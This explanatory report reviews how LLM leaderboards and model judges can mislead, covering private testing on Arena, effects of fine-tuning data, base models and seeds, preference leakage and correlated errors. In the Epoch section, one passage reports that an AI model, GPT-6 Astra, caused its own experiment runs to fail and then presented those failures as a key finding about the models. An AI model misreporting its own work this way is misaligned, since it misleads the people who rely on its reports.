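*The Leaderboard Illusion* also questions whether Arena ranks models fairly. Many of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. They mainly object that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

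Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. The researchers tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and then 1,052, and four other models scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The identical models' scores had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The better of two such scores should be about 6 points above the average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above it. Gains of this size would matter among today's leaders, since only 26 points separate the first and tenth chat models. But this luck fades as a released model collects new votes. Picking the version that Arena's voters like best gives a lasting advantage, but that advantage is weak evidence of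 how well the model does elsewhere.

The paper's own simulations are less certain evidence of the effect's size, because its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20.

The other complaint is that access to Arena's data is unequal. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Training on such data raised the Cohere model's win rate considerably, so this access could give large companies an advantage on Arena and on any benchmark with similar prompts.

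In December 2024, after the researchers had asked about unequal treatment, Arena committed in its published policy to showing models at a consistent rate. The policy also lets Arena retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models in its series, or cheaper and better ones from other companies, have replaced it. Retiring old models leaves more votes for new ones. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting visitors try models still in development, but they object that Arena did not follow its policy in practice. In early 2025, some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

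These problems make Arena a weaker standard for deciding which judge has the right order among models a few points apart.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with models' performance on its own staff's work. People graded that work by hand, so the comparison tests benchmark scores in general, not model judges. It is still relevant because an index that averages many benchmarks should depend less on any one mix of tasks than a single judge-based ranking does.

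In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on tasks that included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, by the standard Epoch sets for employees. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for their successors and four other models. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

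The tie in October fits the index, on which the two models are only two points apart by Lee's figures. But that round had only 11 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and one model might do better than the other on another organisation's work.

The order of models probably also depends on the kind of task. In October, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, so they can miss differences in judgment between models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

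## Why models trained on similar data can score differently

Researchers made both Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B by training LLaMA-13B further on text from OpenAI's models. Yet on MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Alpaca's answers an average score of 4.53 and Vicuna's 6.39.

"Similar data" can mean several things because developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests and answers, which people or a stronger model (the teacher) may have written. Two models can share their pretraining text, their fine-tuning conversations, or only a teacher.

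Much else can still differ:

- the base model and its size
- the amount of fine-tuning data and how the developers selected it
- any later preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers
- the training settings, such as the number of passes over the data
- the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples
- the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins
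- the length of the answers the model learns to write

### The LLaMA family on two tests

Zheng and colleagues tested eight members of this family on both MT-Bench and MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Alpaca's training data are 52,000 single requests with short answers, while Vicuna's are conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The researchers also trained the smaller Vicuna on two subsets of that collection, one with only the opening turn of each conversation and the other with 3,000 varied conversations with GPT-4.

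| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | Average answer in the data (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 65 | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 343 | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, opening turns | 184 million | 473 | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 373 | 47.1 | 6.00 |
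| LLaMA-13B | none | – | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 65 | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million | 373 | 52.1 | 6.39 |

The amount of data explains little of Alpaca's low score. Alpaca-7B and the selected version of Vicuna-7B learned from almost the same number of tokens, but Vicuna scored 1.41 points higher. Vicuna also didn't need training on follow-up questions, which account for half of MT-Bench's marks, since the version trained only on opening turns did just as well. Other possible causes include the source and length of the training answers, but the table can't separate their effects.

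The selected Vicuna-7B scored lower than Alpaca-7B on MMLU but much higher when GPT-4 was the judge. Training on a few thousand conversations had given it a style that GPT-4 rated highly but had added little to its knowledge.

Models with nearly equal judge scores can also differ substantially on other tests. The three versions of Vicuna-7B are within 0.09 points of each other on MT-Bench, well under the 0.2 points that Ayyagari considers the smallest meaningful lead. On MMLU they range from 37.3% to 47.1%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the best version is almost twice as far above guessing as the worst. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have concluded that the extra 365 million training tokens made no difference.

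### Copying a stronger model

Many developers, including Vicuna's, hoped to match ChatGPT by training models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them at least as good. Using a larger base model raised the ratings, but adding more imitation data barely changed them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

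Tests of factual knowledge gave different results. The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31% on it. The "broad" data are general conversations, and the "narrow" data are 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote to resemble the test.

| Base model | No imitation | Broad data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA-13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

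The same teacher wrote both sets of answers, but training on the narrow set raised accuracy and training on the broad set lowered it. Format may account for part of this difference. The test gives credit only for an exact match, and models learned to answer in a few words from the narrow set but to write paragraphs from the broad one.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. In one example, an imitation explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, list and summary like ChatGPT's, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters were not specialists and could easily miss such errors.

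Vicuna-7B gained 12 points on MMLU from training on ShareGPT conversations, so the claim that imitation adds no ability is too strong. Gudibande and colleagues saw no MMLU gain from broad data, but the studies used different amounts of data and different training settings, and nobody has shown which difference matters. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. If so, a model could score higher on MMLU after fine-tuning without gaining any new knowledge.

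### Changing the data or the base model

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-13B separately on each of 12 datasets. They put all the data into one chat template, so the template can't explain the differences in score. The last column gives the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Fine-tuning data | Average answer length in the data | MMLU | School mathematics | AlpacaEval |
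|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9% | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3% | 15.0% | 58.1% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0% | 9.5% | 21.9% |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 53 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| Flan V2 (older language tasks) | 31 | 50.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |

Of the 12 datasets, Flan V2 produced the best result on MMLU and the worst with the judge, GPT-4. The CoT data produced the best mathematics result but a win rate of only 6%. Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 judged answers only by their token count, and a longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted.

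The comparison between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca is the closest to a controlled test of how the teacher model affects scores, because both were trained on the same 52,000 instructions. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's nearly tripled the win rate but raised the MMLU score by less than two points. The gain in win rate may partly reflect answer length and the choice of judge, since GPT-4's answers were more than twice as long and GPT-4 was also the judge.

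The reverse experiment kept the fine-tuning data fixed and changed the base model, and win rates differed by more than 30 points. With one mixture of human-written and model-written data, the win rate was 23.5% for Pythia 6.9B, 25.9% for OPT 6.7B, 48.6% for LLaMA-7B and 57.3% for Llama 2 7B. These models are nearly the same size, but the two LLaMA models were pretrained on at least three times as much text as the other two.

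A larger model doesn't always get a higher score. The 65-billion-weight LLaMA trained on that mixture won 61.8% of its comparisons, less than the 13-billion-weight ShareGPT model in the table. But the LLaMA model solved 59% of the mathematics problems, while the ShareGPT model solved 27%. GPT-4 also gave the 7-billion-weight model trained on the mixture a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-weight model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), but people rated more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

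Wang and colleagues partly disagree with the *False Promise* paper. Training LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT data raised its MMLU score by 7 points and its mathematics score by 12.5, but lowered its accuracy on questions in other languages by almost 13. They conclude that imitation can add real skills if the data cover those skills. The gains from the narrow Natural Questions data fit this conclusion.

A later, larger study supports the idea that a dataset's effect depends on the base model. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets, and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Some base models improved with nearly every dataset, while others hardly improved at all. Models from the same family responded similarly. A dataset usually helped more if the base model already assigned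 its text a high probability, and that probability predicted the gain better than the similarity between the dataset's topics and the test's.

A stronger teacher model does not guarantee a better student. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) reached this conclusion after training five small base models on answers from 20 teachers and scoring the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

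### The same data and the same base model

Even two models with the same base and the same training examples can score very differently. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to 180 prompts. One version beat another that differed only in these settings by 146 to 27 with 7 ties, a win rate of 83%.

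The settings could also reverse a comparison between datasets. Moon and colleagues compared LIMA, 1,000 examples that people chose for quality, with the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's data. Under at least five combinations of settings, the model trained on the long Alpaca answers won on all three tests, and under at least two others, the model trained on LIMA won on all three. Many published studies trained for only three passes over such small datasets, but 15 passes produced much better models. Some of the reported differences between datasets may therefore reflect undertrained models.

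Preference training can also make models with a shared training history score differently. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 versions, it more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score. This put the model, which has 8 billion weights, above a version of GPT-4.

### How much depends on the random seed

Retraining a model with only the random seed changed shows how much of a score difference could be due to chance in training. This variation is separate from the judge's run-to-run noise, because each seed produces a different model.

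The difference in scores between runs of the same training method ranges from negligible to large. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of one method scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on factual questions, while four runs of another scored between 66.5% and 69.9%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points) on a test of cause and effect, but only 0.07 (0.3 points) on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

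The usual margin of error covers only variation from the choice of test questions, not variation from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance from training was about twice the variance from the questions. If the two are independent, the total variance is about three times the usual figure, so the margin of error should be about 1.7 (√3) times as wide.

Seeds matter less for a model's broad habits. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did, but the groups overlapped a lot. On a scale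 where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

These experiments measured accuracy, harmfulness and biases, so they don't show how often a new seed would change a model's place in a ranking based on a judge's preferences.

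### When the judge was also the teacher

A judge may favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

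For two teachers, A and B, the preference leakage score is the average of two numbers. The first is

(win rate of A's student with judge A − mean) / mean,

where the mean is the average of that student's win rates with judges A and B. The second is the same calculation for B's student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, the mean is 50% and the score is 10 / 50, or 20%.

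| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, the highest score would mean that each judge picks its own student in about 64% of comparisons. Bias this large would be enough to reverse most close orderings in a ranking.

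However, the score can't show which judge is biased. The two students are compared with each other, so their win rates with any one judge add up to 100%. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, then Gemini gives its own student 60%. The results would look the same if only Gemini favoured its own student and the other two judges were neutral, or if GPT-4o and Llama shared a preference.

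A smaller test with human labels gives better evidence of bias. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model they count as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Judged against the human labels, GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student's answer more often than the other answer, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Changing the prompt didn't help, but a correction based on separate examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. GPT-4's general preference for long or tidy answers could still explain part of the difference.

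Leakage was lower when the judge and student were less closely related. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was also lower (5.2%) when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for preference training instead of writing them. Mixing in other data reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

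Judges don't seem to need to recognise their students to favour them. Each judge did about as well as guessing when asked whether an answer came from its own student. But a small program trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting instead had nearly the same effect, which suggests that much of the leakage comes from presentation.

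Vicuna's MT-Bench scores could include some of this bias, especially for the version trained entirely on GPT-4's conversations. The bias doesn't explain why Vicuna-13B beat Alpaca-13B, because Arena's human voters also ranked Vicuna higher. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard than on Arena, but the difference is too small and the models too few to prove anything.

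### Models that make the same mistakes

Shared training could also affect judges that only check whether an answer is right. Suppose a judge and a model each answer 100 multiple-choice questions, with these invented results:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 55 | 5 |
| **Model wrong** | 25 | 15 |

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and that it and the judge are both right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it accepts the 55 correct answers plus any of the 15 where both chose the same wrong option. If they chose the same wrong option a third of the time, as they would by chance, the model scores 55 + 5 = 60%. If an equally accurate model related to the judge chose the same wrong option 80% of the time, it would score 55 + 12 = 67%.

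Language models choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer or a base architecture each raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points. Some of these models were also used as judges, and they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

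The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. This may help explain why using judges from different companies helped Kohli's panel so little.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when judges marked written answers without a reference solution. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of answers by the small Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

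Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a formula built like Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement expected between two unrelated models as accurate as the pair being compared, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. The formula uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. Across nine judges and 39 ranked models, a model's similarity to the judge correlated with the judge's score at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since better models also resemble strong judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

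Neither study could observe or change the models' training data, so neither proves that shared data cause the shared mistakes. Ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key could also lead unrelated models to the same wrong option. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found matching errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. It lists shared training as one of several possible causes, but doesn't have the data to separate them.

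Mistakes that judges share can change the conclusion of a comparison. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

### What remains conjecture

Controlled experiments have shown that changing only the base model, the fine-tuning data, the training settings or the preference training can change a judge's score. Most of these changes combine several causes. Replacing Pythia with LLaMA changes the pretraining text, its amount and the model's design, so no comparison here isolates the effect of the text. Replacing one teacher with another changes the accuracy, style and length of the answers. Length has a separate effect, because GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose when researchers just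 asked it for more detail, but it is unknown how much of Vicuna's lead over Alpaca came from length. These studies also did not test how the chat template affects a judge's ranking.

Explanations of the gaps between commercial models are weaker still. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether two models learned from similar text or whether one learned from the judge's answers. For open-weight models, researchers could train each version with several seeds and have several unrelated judges rank all the results. *Preference Leakage* comes closest to this design, with three judges, but it doesn't report how much its scores vary between seeds.
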